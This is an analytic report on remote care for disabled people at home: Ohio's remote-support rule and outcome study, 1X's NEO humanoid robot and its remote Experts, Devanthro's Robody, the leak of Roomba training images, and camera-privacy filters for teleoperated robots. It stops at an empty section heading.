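Before the service starts, the resident and everyone who lives with them must consent in writing, or a guardian must do so for them. The form must explain whether staff will watch or listen, where in the home, and whether they will record. The rule doesn't ban cameras from particular rooms, so a lot depends on how carefully people read the form. The service plan must also set out what happens if the resident asks to have the equipment turned off.

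Outside the hours they are paid to provide the service, providers may not activate equipment that lets staff see, hear or record the home. They must restrict access to authorised people and encrypt the data. Recordings are optional, but after a major incident providers must keep any that exist, along with sensor data and written notes, for at least seven years.

Ohio's rule requires every monitoring base to have backup power and, where necessary, other safeguards such as a second internet connection. Providers also need a written procedure for testing the equipment. The rule does not require backup power in the resident's home. According to the Nisonger Center's *Remote Support Frequently Asked Questions*, if the electricity fails there, direct-support staff get a notification and respond "in a timely manner".

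### Results for 214 adults

Tassé and Wagner (2025), in *Remote Support Services*, studied 214 adults in Ohio, comparing those who had remote support on top of their usual services with those who had only the usual services. The two groups did about equally well in most areas. People with remote support tended to have more friends and social activities, and more of them could name a best friend. They also felt lonely more often and sometimes had more rules about visitors.

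It isn't clear that remote support caused any of these differences. The Nisonger Center's *Using Remote Support Services Technologies to Enhance Independent Living* describes a plan to recruit people who had used remote support for at least a year and compare them with people from an existing survey who were similar in age, type of home and severity of disability. Nobody was to be assigned to a group at random, and more sociable people may be more likely to choose a service that gives them evenings without staff in the house. The results would also leave out anyone who gave up remote support within a year, and those are the people for whom it is most likely to have gone badly.

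Remote support costs less per hour than staff in the home, but total annual costs were sometimes higher, especially when people used both. Tassé and Wagner suggest that remote support may still help fill gaps when there aren't enough caregivers. In some states almost half of direct support workers quit each year, so it is realistic to assume 50% annual turnover when planning a household's training.

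Tassé and Wagner's summary doesn't report how often remote staff called the backup, how long the backup took to arrive, or whether anyone was harmed in the meantime. That information would be the most useful for robots. The summary supports the claim that remote staff can replace some in-person hours without making life worse overall, but not the claim that a backup person arrives in time.

### What a robot service would need as well

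The Ohio staff can look, listen, talk and telephone, but they can't move anything in the home. Most remote care that has lasted has the same limit. Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027), in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, reviewed 93 systems and found only four in sustained use. All four analysed data, raised alerts or made recommendations, and left the action to people. None of the 22 systems that could prepare, trigger or carry out an action had got beyond a pilot. Ragusa and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that more autonomy holds a system back. They suggest a plausible explanation is that systems that act have more safety and oversight requirements to meet.

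Much of the Ohio rule would suit a robot service almost unchanged. Remote operators should be awake and free of other work, everyone in the home should consent, and the provider should log when it called for help and when help came.

The biggest difference appears when the equipment fails. A failed door sensor leaves the resident less well protected but adds no new danger to the room, whereas a robot arm that fails while holding hot tea over someone's lap creates one. Sending the backup person is enough when a sensor fails. For the arm, the rule would also have to require a safe waiting state that the robot can reach without the operator or the network, and brakes or a battery to keep the arm from dropping when the power fails, since backup power at the monitoring base would not hold it up.

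For the same reason, turning off the robot needs more thought than turning off a camera. A camera can be turned off as soon as a resident withdraws consent, but if the resident withdraws consent halfway through a drink, the robot's arm needs to move away and put the cup down first. Consent to being seen is also separate from consent to being touched, and a resident may well give one without the other.

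Ohio's limit on cameras would also be awkward to apply to robots, because a robot that works alone between paid sessions needs its cameras to avoid the furniture. A rule for robots would have to allow this while preventing staff from looking through the cameras. It would also have to protect the controls as strictly as the pictures, since anyone who broke into the system could move the robot's arm.

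The rule requires providers to train their remote staff and the resident, but not an unpaid backup person. A sister who comes because her brother has had a seizure or sounds confused can help without technical knowledge. But if a robot arm has pinned him to the mattress, she has to know where the stop button is and how to free him. She would need the same half-hour of practice as a paid caregiver.

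The most useful part of the rule to borrow is the arrival time in the service plan, though a robot would need a separate time for each task. For the man with the cup, the plan might give a backup person forty minutes to arrive when the robot carries cold water and five when it carries hot tea, which would rule out tea unless a neighbour had agreed to come. The plan would allow feeding only with someone in the room.

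## Company operators in the home, from 1X NEO to Robody

Ohio's remote staff can talk to a resident and phone for help, but they can't pick up a cup. 1X, an American robot company with Norwegian roots, is taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot that would let its employees do so. NEO is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body under a knitted suit. 1X intends it to do household chores by itself. For a chore it can't do alone, the owner can book a 1X employee, called an Expert, to guide it remotely with a virtual-reality (VR) headset.

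### What $20,000 buys

*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), 1X's launch announcement, lists two ways to pay. Early Access costs $20,000 and includes priority delivery in 2026. A subscription costs $499 a month and starts later. Subscribers must commit to six months (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*), so the cheapest way to try NEO costs just under $3,000. A subscriber would pay for 40 months before reaching the purchase price.

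According to the announcement, NEO will open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. 1X's product page, *NEO*, calls this "basic autonomy" that will grow with use. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, has said the robot can't pick up anything hot, sharp or overly heavy. It might therefore bring someone in bed a cup of water, but not hot tea.

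Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), customers who order now pay a deposit to join a waiting list with no promised date. They can get the deposit back until 14 days after 1X invites them to buy, and 1X can cancel at any time. The published specifications are "a general illustration" and not a warranty. Customers see the full terms of sale only when they buy.

Neither the product page nor the pre-order terms give a number of Expert hours, and operators are expensive. If an hour of an Expert's time costs 1X $30, the whole $499 would pay for less than 17 hours a month, or about half an hour a day. If 1X also has to recover the robot's $20,000 price over five years, at $333 a month, the remaining $166 would pay for five and a half hours a month. Covering the six hours a day that the man spends alone would cost about $5,400 a month. Booking is a way to ration this time. For comparison, $499 would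 buy nearly 53 hours of Ohio's remote support with an unpaid backup, though without a robot.

### A session with an Expert

Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair wants NEO to fold her laundry, but it hasn't learned how. According to The Jerusalem Post, she can use the app to choose when an operator may take control and for which tasks. She can limit the operator to the laundry and exclude the desk where she keeps her bank letters.

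At the agreed time, she has to let the Expert in with a spoken command or a tap on her phone. The Expert can't connect whenever they like, according to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account of the service. When the Expert connects, light rings on the sides of the robot's head change colour and stay that way until the Expert disconnects. This improves on the SRS robot, which gave no sign of its own that a person was controlling it. The lights don't help a blind user or someone lying in bed with the robot behind them, but a spoken announcement would reach both.

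The Expert, who works in the United States, sees the room through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about the eye level of a standing adult. The Expert moves two hand controllers, and NEO's arms follow. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* points out that the Expert can also hear what the robot hears. If the woman's sister drops in for coffee halfway through, the Expert may hear their conversation.

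The owner can limit what the Expert sees by marking parts of the home as no-go zones, which NEO will not enter. 1X also offers to blur people in the picture. The Robot Report says that faces are blurred, while The Jerusalem Post says that whole figures are hidden from the operator. Smartmania notes that even if the blurring works perfectly, the operator can still see the dishes in the sink and the letters on the table. The no-go zones also apply when NEO is working alone, so it won't clean a bathroom that the owner has closed to it.

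These limits suit households where people can leave the room while the robot works. The man with the cup needs NEO only in his bedroom, so making that room off-limits would leave him without its help. Blurring his image would protect his privacy while the operator tidies, but the operator has to see his face to bring a straw to his lips.

After the Expert helps NEO with the laundry, 1X can train its AI model on what the Expert did, so that NEO needs less help with the next load.

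### The company's need for data and the owner's right to refuse

"If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," Børnich told The Wall Street Journal. He said people who buy NEO in 2026 are agreeing to a "social contract". Yet the company tells owners who don't want to contribute data that "you can always opt out" in its FAQ, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025).

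Both statements can be true, because one household can refuse without holding up the training as long as enough others agree. But Børnich also said that the more data owners give up, the more useful 1X can be to them. Smartmania reports a promise that NEO will work without data sharing, but how well it would work is unclear. Someone who depends on the robot for water has much less freedom to refuse than someone who wants help with dusting and can put up with a clumsier robot.

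Opting out keeps recordings out of training, but the Expert still sees the room live. NEO also still sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a task during autonomous work, although the company says it doesn't intend to store this data there. If an owner opts out later, the model may already have learned from her home. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind" sensitive data from a trained model.

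1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which customers accept when they pre-order, is less detailed than the FAQ. It covers website visits, payments and job applications, but doesn't mention video from the robot. The terms of sale may cover this, and buyers would do well to check them for the opt-out before paying the remaining $19,800.

TechRadar also asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot that learns from data in their home. Of the 870 who answered, 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, 340 chose "Sounds awful and a total breach of privacy", and only 48 were happy to let NEO train there. Followers of a technology site who answer a poll aren't typical buyers, and few of them are likely to need a robot to fetch a drink. Still, 1X can't assume that most customers share its chief executive's view of the contract.

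### From a near fall in 2025 to production in 2026

When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO in October 2025, an operator in a headset controlled everything it did. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold a shirt, and it nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher. The Daring Fireball post *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) called the product a scam and predicted that it would never achieve practical autonomy.

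Road to VR suggested that the clumsiness arises because a consumer headset with hand controllers doesn't let the operator feel whether a surface is soft or hard. The operator therefore probably works by sight alone. DLR built its HUG station to provide that sense of touch. Speed matters less, since nobody has to wait beside the laundry. At two minutes each, 20 items would take 40 minutes and cost $20 in Expert time at the rate assumed above.

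The near fall is more troubling than the slow folding because a human was in control. An operator can recognise a dishwasher and still misjudge how hard the robot can push the door without losing its balance. Even with an Expert at the controls, NEO could fall on someone who can't move away.

1X has changed both NEO's software and its hands since that test a year ago. In January 2026 it presented the 1X World Model, which is meant to take over jobs that have needed an Expert. Given a task, the model generates a short video of how the robot should do it and turns the video into movements. In 1X's demonstrations, NEO irons a shirt, waters plants and scrubs a plate. Smartmania reports that NEO has trouble pouring and must compute for about 12 seconds to plan five seconds of movement. As with move-and-wait, such pauses are harmless when the robot is ironing a shirt but risky near a person's face.

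NEO's new hands, which arrived in July, each have 25 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, and skin that can feel a glass begin to slip. The Next Web's *Home robots already walk. 1X’s new hands try to solve the part* (2026) judged them the most convincing part of NEO, but called for a demonstration of the robot doing an ordinary chore from start to finish without help. The article is a journalist's assessment of the design and reports no new test. A success rate over many attempts in unfamiliar homes, like the one Figure reported, would be much more informative.

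1X (2026) announced on 30 April that its factory in Hayward, California, had begun full-scale production, with capacity for 10,000 robots a year. The company planned to send the first robots to its laboratory and to "Internal Home Testing", then ship to customers later in 2026. Smartmania reports that employees had priority for robots from the first weeks of production and that some American customers should receive theirs before the end of the year. In autumn 2026, Market Business News still described the deliveries as company plans, not evidence of widespread use. None of these accounts confirms that a customer has received a NEO.

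1X says it sold its entire first-year capacity, more than 10,000 robots, within five days of the launch. These customers had paid refundable deposits of $200 each, about $2 million in total, compared with some $200 million if all of them bought the robot outright. The deposits show strong interest, but not how many customers will complete the purchase.

1X will learn a lot from home testing with employees about how NEO handles laundry and narrow doorways. The tests are weaker evidence about supervision, because an employee who sees NEO wobble can probably step back or steady it, and knows whom to call.

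### Why booking doesn't help with a sudden failure

Booked help works well for the woman with the laundry, who can wait until Thursday. But suppose the man with the cup has a NEO instead of the bedside arm, and it stops at eleven with the cup in its hand. If he asks for a session, the next free one might be at two. If he had booked one hour of the six he spends alone, and failures came at random, an Expert would be connected for only one failure in six. He could improve the odds by saving harder jobs for the booked hour, such as having a parcel opened or the bedside table rearranged, but he can't put off drinking until then.

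Approving the Expert's access may be another obstacle. The man can give a spoken command, but Henry Evans can't speak and would need an app that works with his head tracker and mouse button. The SRS design waived approval in emergencies, while The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X blocks any control the owner hasn't approved. An owner might prefer to approve particular hours and tasks in advance, so that an operator could connect when the robot reports that it is stuck. This is less private than approving each session, and the user should be able to withdraw permission at any time.

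The owner may not be the person who needs the robot. If a daughter buys NEO for her mother, the daughter can approve a session from her office while her mother is getting dressed. A robot service for disabled people should ask everyone in the home for consent, as Ohio does, and also let the person in the room end a session.

The table compares the man's needs with what 1X offers on its product page and in its pre-order terms.

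| What the man needs | What 1X offers |
|---|---|
| Laundry folded this week | An Expert session at a scheduled time |
| Help within minutes when the robot stops | No stated response time |
| Someone who notices when he can't call | An app for the owner to monitor NEO, but no promise that staff will watch |
| Help with feeding or moving in bed | No claim that NEO is suitable for care |

The launch announcement promises "personalized assistance", but its examples are reminders, recipes and language lessons. The pre-order terms limit the robot to "personal, domestic use", which would presumably allow a disabled person to use their own NEO at home but probably wouldn't allow a care agency to place robots with its clients.

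1X is selling NEO to do housework, so it hasn't broken a promise here. The risk is that a family buys it and also relies on it for supervision. Someone who sees "Expert Mode" in the app may well assume that an expert is there when things go wrong.

NEO's own safety features therefore matter more than its operators when a failure is fast. 1X says that safety-critical functions run on the robot's onboard computer, so they shouldn't have to wait for a network. The joints give way when someone pushes them, and covers keep fingers out. The company also lists a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250. This measure comes from car crash tests and describes how violently a head speeds up or stops. For a steady deceleration it is roughly

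$$\text{HIC} = t\,a^{2.5}$$

where $t$ is the duration in seconds and $a$ is the deceleration in multiples of gravity. A score of 250 corresponds to about 49 times gravity for 15 thousandths of a second. 1X doesn't specify on the page which collision it measured. A low score is good news about a bump from a moving arm. But an arm that leans steadily on someone's chest hardly jolts the head at all, so it would score close to zero while the person struggled to breathe.

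### Relatives with a headset, and Robody

On its product page, 1X also invites owners to pilot NEO "from anywhere in the world" with the app and a VR device, so a relative could act as a remote operator. The page lists no booking requirement for owners. The man's sister might therefore be able to connect as soon as he calls, long before an Expert is free, and use NEO to take the cup instead of driving forty minutes to do it herself.

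She would need to have a headset within reach and know how to use it. The SRS team stopped letting relatives drive the robot by video because they kept hitting walls, and a NEO operator also has to manage two arms. She might gain nothing on everyday chores, since cleaning a home by remote control takes as long as ordinary cleaning, as Richard Foulds pointed out in a reader comment on an article about NEO. His objection is weaker when she would otherwise make an eighty-minute round trip to move a cup.

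Devanthro, a robotics company in Munich, has designed its Robody around this kind of help. Relatives and professional caregivers would operate the robot remotely to provide care around the clock. Devanthro designed Robody for people who need care, while 1X designed NEO for chores that nobody wants to do. Robody's operators would also know things that 1X's Experts don't. For example, a professional caregiver knows that a sleepy person shouldn't be given a drink, and a daughter knows that her father says he is fine when he isn't.

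"Around the clock" could mean that an operator is always connected and watching, or that one is available at any hour but connects only after an alarm. An operator who is always watching might notice that the user has slipped down in bed and can't call. The alarm-only service is far more private and much cheaper, but it can't help with a failure that neither the user nor the robot reports.

Watching one home continuously takes 168 hours a week, which requires 4.2 operators working 40 hours each, or about five once holidays and illness are included. At $30 an hour, this would cost $5,040 a week. Relatives could cover some of the hours without pay, but they would then spend their evenings in a headset. A provider can cut the cost by having each operator look after several homes, but two users may then need the same operator at once.

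On-demand help can also be very brief. Suppose a robot loses its grip on a cupboard handle, and an operator connects, moves the hand two centimetres and leaves after ten seconds. Six such corrections a day would take one minute of an operator's time. The provider would still pay for operators to be available, much as Ohio pays more when an agency is on standby. Short corrections save the most when robots in many households rarely fail at the same time.

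Like any remotely operated robot, Robody would still need a backup person nearby in case its arm or the home internet fails. Before cutting any visits, a household should ask Devanthro how quickly operators answer at night, how often they fail to connect, and who comes to the home when that happens.

### What company operators do well

An Expert who guides NEOs all day gets the practice that household helpers such as Jane Evans lack. A 1X employee might fold shirts in five homes in one morning, using identical robots and controls. The company, rather than the family, would have to train each new operator.

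Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, argues that 1X should make remote operation its main business. He had yet to see a humanoid complete a whole household chore, and thought NEO would disappoint customers who expected autonomy in 2026. He argues that a remote worker could do useful jobs much sooner, in private homes, hotels or homes for older people. Subscriptions would bring in money while recordings of the work improved the robot, making remote operation "both a business model and an autonomy pipeline".

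The pipeline is plausible, since a person who does a chore through NEO gives the model examples of movements that the robot's own body can make. But booked sessions skew the training data toward chores that owners already know are difficult. When NEO gets stuck unexpectedly, no Expert is there to demonstrate a recovery. HG-DAgger, a training method that records only human recoveries, was designed to use those demonstrations. An on-demand service would collect more of them, so it would probably teach the robot more of the skills that a user who lives alone needs it to have.

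Remote operation could also open care work to people who can't lift a patient or travel between homes, including people with motor impairments like those who drove Stretch in the kitchen experiment. Many of them couldn't use a headset and two hand controllers, so 1X would have to offer other controls as well.

### Cheap labour and dependence on one firm

The cost of operators, which makes booking attractive, also puts pressure on wages. In the example above, 1X had $166 a month left for operators after paying for the robot, enough for five and a half hours at $30 an hour or 33 hours at $5. NEO's Experts currently work in the United States, but any company in this business has a strong reason to move the job to a country with lower wages. Users would get more help for their money, but the workers would have less bargaining power and the connection would often be slower.

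Crowe recommends that 1X protect the anonymity of its operators. Operators need protection from customers who might harass them, but a user who needs help with a drink every day would do better with a few operators who know how far he can turn his head. He may also reasonably want to know who was operating the robot in his bedroom on Monday. 1X could give him most of this by assigning him a stable team and sharing their first names, without revealing anyone's address.

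The most serious objection for a disabled user is that one company makes, trains and repairs the robot and employs the people who help when it gets stuck. If 1X went bankrupt, Expert sessions would end as soon as the staff stopped work. NEO could probably still use some skills on its own computer, but tasks that need the company's servers would fail. It might still be able to open the front door, for example, but not finish the laundry.

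Repairs would be a problem too. 1X makes its own motors, batteries and transmissions, so it controls supply, but other workshops have few places to buy parts. The company rates the drive that moves the joints at two million cycles under normal load and 100,000 at three times that load. A joint that went through 2,000 normal cycles a day would reach the limit in 1,000 days, or less than three years. By then, a subscriber would still be several months short of having paid $20,000.

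A bankruptcy or merger could also put another company in charge of the robot. 1X's 2025 privacy policy allows it to sell or transfer personal information in either event, and its pre-order terms let it assign its obligations to another company without asking the customer. These documents govern the website and the deposit, but if the terms of sale contain similar clauses, an owner who trusted 1X to see inside her home could find another company's operators doing so.

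1X could also withdraw its remote operators even if the company is thriving. It promises that NEO will need these Experts less and less. Most customers would benefit, because their chores are common and the model will learn them first. But a man who needs a straw held at an unusual angle may still want a human operator after everyone else has stopped booking them. He would then be asking the company to keep a service running for very few people.

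A contract could reduce this risk by requiring several months' notice before the service ends, access to spare parts, and a way for another provider's operators to control the robot. The household also needs a plan that doesn't involve 1X. If it has given up a caregiver's afternoon visit because NEO brings the water, it should know how many days the agency would need to restore that visit and who would bring the water until then.

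## What a remote viewer sees, from leaked Roomba images to camera filters

An owner's privacy also depends on who handles a robot's pictures after its remote operators disconnect. In 2020, a test version of iRobot's Roomba vacuum photographed a woman sitting on the toilet, and the picture ended up on social media. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2022 that the picture had leaked through the ordinary process of training the vacuum's software.

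### From a bathroom to a Facebook group

Eileen Guo, the reporter who investigated the leak, described the route in an interview, Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023):

1. iRobot placed development versions of the vacuum in the homes of testers in North America, Europe and Asia.
2. The vacuums took pictures as they drove around and sent them to iRobot's servers.
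3. iRobot passed images to outside companies, including Scale AI in San Francisco, which arranges the labelling of training data.
4. Gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects by hand so that the software could learn to recognise obstacles.
5. Some of these workers posted screenshots to Facebook and Discord groups.

Guo said the workers wanted help identifying strange shapes in homes very different from their own, and weren't trying to violate anyone's privacy. She obtained 15 images, one of which showed the face of a boy of about eight or nine. According to *This sucks*, a blog post by the ad-blocking software company AdGuard, iRobot had shared more than two million images with several contractors. Guo's 15 are only the ones that reached a journalist, so they don't show how many leaked.

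The screenshot of the woman included a note telling labellers not to tag it because it was there only for context, but a worker could still open and copy it. iRobot said it filters out images of people who are naked or otherwise compromised before sharing the data. AdGuard notes that the company didn't say why this one got through.

### What the testers had signed

Nearly a dozen people who had tested iRobot's vacuums between 2019 and 2022 contacted MIT Technology Review after the first report. Several shared their contracts, which *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) examines. The main agreement was about 1,300 words long. It allowed iRobot to use video, images and audio for purposes including "machine learning and object detection", but did not explicitly state that other people would look at personal images. In it, iRobot also promised to vet its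 service providers and bind them to strict confidentiality.

Greg, an engineer who estimates he has tested over 50 products, thinks iRobot broke that promise. Igor, who works in IT for a bank, had understood that the company would tag the videos and thought it had disclosed this responsibly. But he objected to a system that let a contractor export them, and he had no control over what happened two companies further on.

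iRobot replied that the images came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, and that no customer data was involved. The test vacuums carried a visible sticker about video recording. A spokesperson said that tests meant for labelling had their own specific terms, but the company wouldn't share the agreements for the 15 images. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI and said it had notified the people in those images. The testers who contacted MIT Technology Review had heard nothing.

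The company also told Marketplace that the J-series vacuums it sells immediately delete any image in which they detect a person. That is a good rule for a vacuum, which only has to avoid people. A robot that brings a straw to someone's mouth can't discard every picture with a person in it, and those are probably the pictures its maker will most want to learn from.

### Watching, recording and labelling

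*Live viewing* lets an operator see the room while the robot works. A *stored recording* remains after the operator disconnects, and other people may see it months later during *labelling*. A control on one of these may not affect the others.

| Control | Live viewing | Stored recordings | Later labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves each session | Limits when an operator can look | No effect on what the robot records while working alone | No effect |
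| A filter on the operator's screen | Hides what the filter covers | No effect if the robot uploads the original picture | No effect if labellers receive the original |
| Opting out of training | No effect | The company may still keep recordings for repairs or complaints | Should stop it |
| Deleting recordings after a week | No effect | Limits how long they last | No effect on copies already sent out |
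| A cover over the lens | Stops it | Stops new ones | Stops it for anything the camera would have recorded |

Only the lens cover works in every column, and the robot can't use the camera with the cover on.

Tau Robotics began sending humanoid cleaners to homes in San Francisco in 2026. Its technicians wear virtual-reality goggles to see through the robots' cameras and can take over when a robot gets stuck, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Tau also uses video recorded by the robots to train its AI. Antipov (2026), in *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире. Стартап моет квартиры ради тренировки моделей*, reports that residents can't turn off the filming during cleaning. Tau's chief executive says the company has "full control" over the data because it owns the cameras, networking and computers. iRobot's images leaked after it had passed them to another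 company, so Tau's customers should ask whether outside contractors ever see the video.

Robot makers want far more household video than they have. Yang (2026) reports in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that Micro1, a Californian data company, pays about 4,000 people in 71 countries to film themselves doing chores. They send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month, which Micro1 annotates, but one of its executives thinks robots probably need billions. A thousand home robots each recording six hours a day would produce 180,000 hours a month. The people who film for Micro1 choose when to put the camera on, but someone who needs a robot all day doesn't have that choice.

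### What an operator can do without

A camera filter can limit what a remote operator sees. In *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots*, Butler, Huang and colleagues (2015) tested how much of the picture an operator can lose and still do the job.

The researchers first showed 47 people pictures or short videos of nine household objects, including a credit card, pills and an unmade bed, through four filters. One filter blurred the whole picture and another left only the edges of objects. A *superpixel* filter merged neighbouring pixels of similar colour into flat patches, which removes small print but keeps an object's outline. The fourth filter did the same and also changed the colours, which makes familiar brands harder to recognise. People were most comfortable with the two superpixel filters.

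Eighteen other people then operated a PR2, the large two-armed robot that Henry Evans later used at home. It stood behind a barrier in the same room, and they had four minutes to put three objects from a table into a box. Each person tried three views:

- a clean view with the full picture
- an obscured view with the colour-changing superpixel filter, and a 3D picture showing only the uncoloured shapes of objects on the table
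- a box view that replaced each object with a plain box.

Afterwards they took a quiz about what they had seen, including whether medication or political literature was on the table. They then used the robot to snoop for as much information as they could and took the quiz again.

Operators put about as many objects in the box with the obscured view as with the clean one, and found it only slightly harder to use. When they snooped, they did much worse on the quiz with the obscured view. With the clean view, snooping doubled their scores. They pushed objects around to read the labels, held them up to the camera and squeezed them to find out which were fabric. Snooping brought no significant gain with the other two views. The box view was hard to use at first, but people improved a lot with practice, so a company that tested only beginners might reject a strict filter too early.

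With 18 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of performance. Butler and colleagues also didn't study whether the filters led operators to knock things over or cause other accidental harm. A positioning error that would only drop a brush beside a box could injure someone if the robot were holding a spoon.

Hubers, Andrulis and colleagues (2015), in *Video Manipulation Techniques for the Protection of Privacy in Remote Presence Systems*, also found that altered video could protect privacy. People who watched a robot explore an office committed fewer privacy violations with some of the alterations. In a second study, the techniques protected privacy without reducing remote users' task performance. Both papers support filtering for chores like tidying a table, but neither tests it for physical care.

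### Newer filters and what they leave in

Recent work has mostly studied what people want robots to see or what the robots' software needs. In *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 62 people about camera pictures. Two thirds wouldn't let a robot clearly scan everything in their private spaces. They preferred a camera that records little detail over software that removes detail afterwards. Most accepted pictures of a face or identity card at 32 × 32 pixels or less, but preferred 16 × 16 or less for stronger privacy.

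In a second survey, Huang and colleagues showed 149 people pictures from a wheeled service robot as it approached faces, passports, credit cards and private chats. The closer the robot came, the less detail people wanted it to see. Participants were also asked at what resolution they could no longer recognise the private content. The odds of their choosing a lower resolution were about ten times higher at 30 to 45 cm than beyond three metres. The researchers propose letting users set a resolution for each distance.

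That would work well for driving past someone's desk, but not for feeding, where the operator needs the most detail when the robot is closest. Suppose the camera's picture is 40 cm wide at the user's face. At 16 pixels across, each pixel covers 2.5 cm, so an open mouth is about two pixels wide and the operator couldn't tell lips from teeth. At 384 pixels across, the highest resolution in the survey, each pixel covers about a millimetre.

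Another approach hides only chosen objects. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) presents software that conceals them in live video, and demonstrates it on an indoor robot, a ground vehicle and a drone. It reports formal guarantees of privacy and no loss of performance in real-time operation. But a stuck home robot often needs an operator because its software can't recognise something, so the same software can't be relied on to recognise that thing and hide it, as Butler and colleagues pointed out about earlier systems.

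Companies can also remove the picture and send only a map or a set of shapes. In *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, Xu and Ayday (2026) used 120 simulated home scenes to test what a program could infer from such data. They compared three kinds of map that worked equally well for navigation. Given a slightly altered map, their program picked out the right home from a collection 53% of the time with the most private kind and 97% with the least private. Even without labels, the shapes of obstacles often revealed what the objects were. Making the shapes coarser reduced this only partly and made the robot slightly worse at predicting collisions.

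Replacing the name of the object the robot was looking for with a target region worked much better. The robot still reached the object in 99.5% of attempts, but the program became very poor at inferring what the object was. Removing names is therefore worthwhile, though it needs testing for each task. The same caution applies to Ecovacs, which makes Deebot vacuums. A spokesperson quoted in Schneier on Security's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024) said its machines anonymise user information before uploading it, but a picture with no name attached can still show a recognisable bedroom.

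### When the person has to be visible

Even if a filter blurs the person, a remote operator may still see a pill organiser, a hospital letter, a hoist or a packet of incontinence pads, which together reveal a good deal about the user's health. An operator who watches on several days also learns when the caregiver leaves and how long the user is alone. If the keys hang by the door, a photograph may be enough to copy them. Video filters also don't stop the robot's microphone from picking up a conversation with a doctor.

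During physical care, blurring hides what the operator needs to see. An operator helping with a meal has to see whether the person has swallowed, is about to cough or has turned away. When dressing someone, the operator has to see whether a thumb has caught in the sleeve. During a transfer from bed to wheelchair, the operator would have to check the sling under each thigh and the position of the feet, and watch the person's face for pain.

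A better filter for these tasks would blur the room and show only the part of the person that the operator needs to see. For a drink, that might be the cup and the area from the user's nose to their chest. For dressing, a depth picture, which records distance rather than colour, might show where an arm is without showing skin in detail. People in the first survey by Huang and colleagues generally saw depth pictures as more private than ordinary ones. But a depth picture wouldn't show that someone's lips had turned blue. A company should test such a filter with trained care workers and a dummy before using it with real users, and should count unsafe contacts as well as finished tasks.

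### People who can't leave the picture

iRobot's agreement encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive from the spaces where the vacuum operated, including children. The man with the cup can't remove himself from his bedroom. He can't turn the robot's head away or put a cloth over the lens, and the room where he eats is also the one where someone washes him. He needs a switch for the operator's view and the recording that he can work by voice or with whatever movement he has left, and a way to confirm that both are off.

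A caregiver who comes for an hour to wash him may find that a robot has recorded her face, her voice and how she does her job. Ohio's remote-support rule requires written consent from everyone who lives in the home, but she only visits. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a group that campaigns against surveillance, objected that iRobot's agreement left one person to "unilaterally affirm the consent of every person within the home". A paid caregiver may also feel unable to refuse if she could lose shifts for objecting.

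The household could avoid most of this by turning off the operator's view and the recording whenever a caregiver arrives. She is in the room and can stop the robot herself if she has learned how. She can ask for the camera to be turned on during a difficult lift.

Relatives' access to the camera creates a problem that a company's privacy policy won't solve. A daughter who can use the camera to free a stuck arm can also use it to check whether her father has eaten lunch, who is visiting him and whether he is drinking. She may mean well, but he can't avoid her by going into another room. The robot could give her access only when he calls or it reports a fault, then end it when she has finished. He should also have a record of who connected and for how long, which the robot can read aloud.

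### Relatives, strangers and the people surveys miss

Who operates a robot strongly affects how people judge its camera. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues, 2019) reports four online studies in which people watched animated videos of a home telepresence robot. Their privacy judgments differed greatly depending on whether the introduction described the operator as a stranger or a close confidante. But a relative isn't always a confidante, and someone may find it easier to accept help with the toilet from a trained stranger than from their own son.

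In the SRS survey, older people preferred relatives and accepted a call centre as a last resort. Butler and colleagues cite research in which privacy was a major concern for older adults considering a telepresence robot. They also cite a study in which older adults did less to protect their privacy around a robot than around a camera. If that holds for home assistive robots, a friendly-looking machine may make people forget that someone could be watching.

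Disabled users are largely missing from this evidence. The average age of respondents was 27 or 28 in each of the two surveys by Huang and colleagues and the two by Butler and colleagues. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a large sample of older or disabled people, who might be among the first to use such robots. Someone who depends on the robot for a drink may accept more exposure than these respondents would, but that shouldn't count as indifference to privacy.

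People in the study by Butler and colleagues worried more about a credit card or a messy room when they saw a picture of it than when they only read its name. When asked whether they would show operators a clearer picture in return for better work, 59% said yes in some cases, for example if certain objects stayed hidden. Another 19% said yes without conditions, and 16% said no. Before asking for consent, a company should therefore show each user what an operator would see of that user's room with each filter on. It should ask again after a few weeks, when the user has some idea of how often an operator connects.

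### A stranger at the controls

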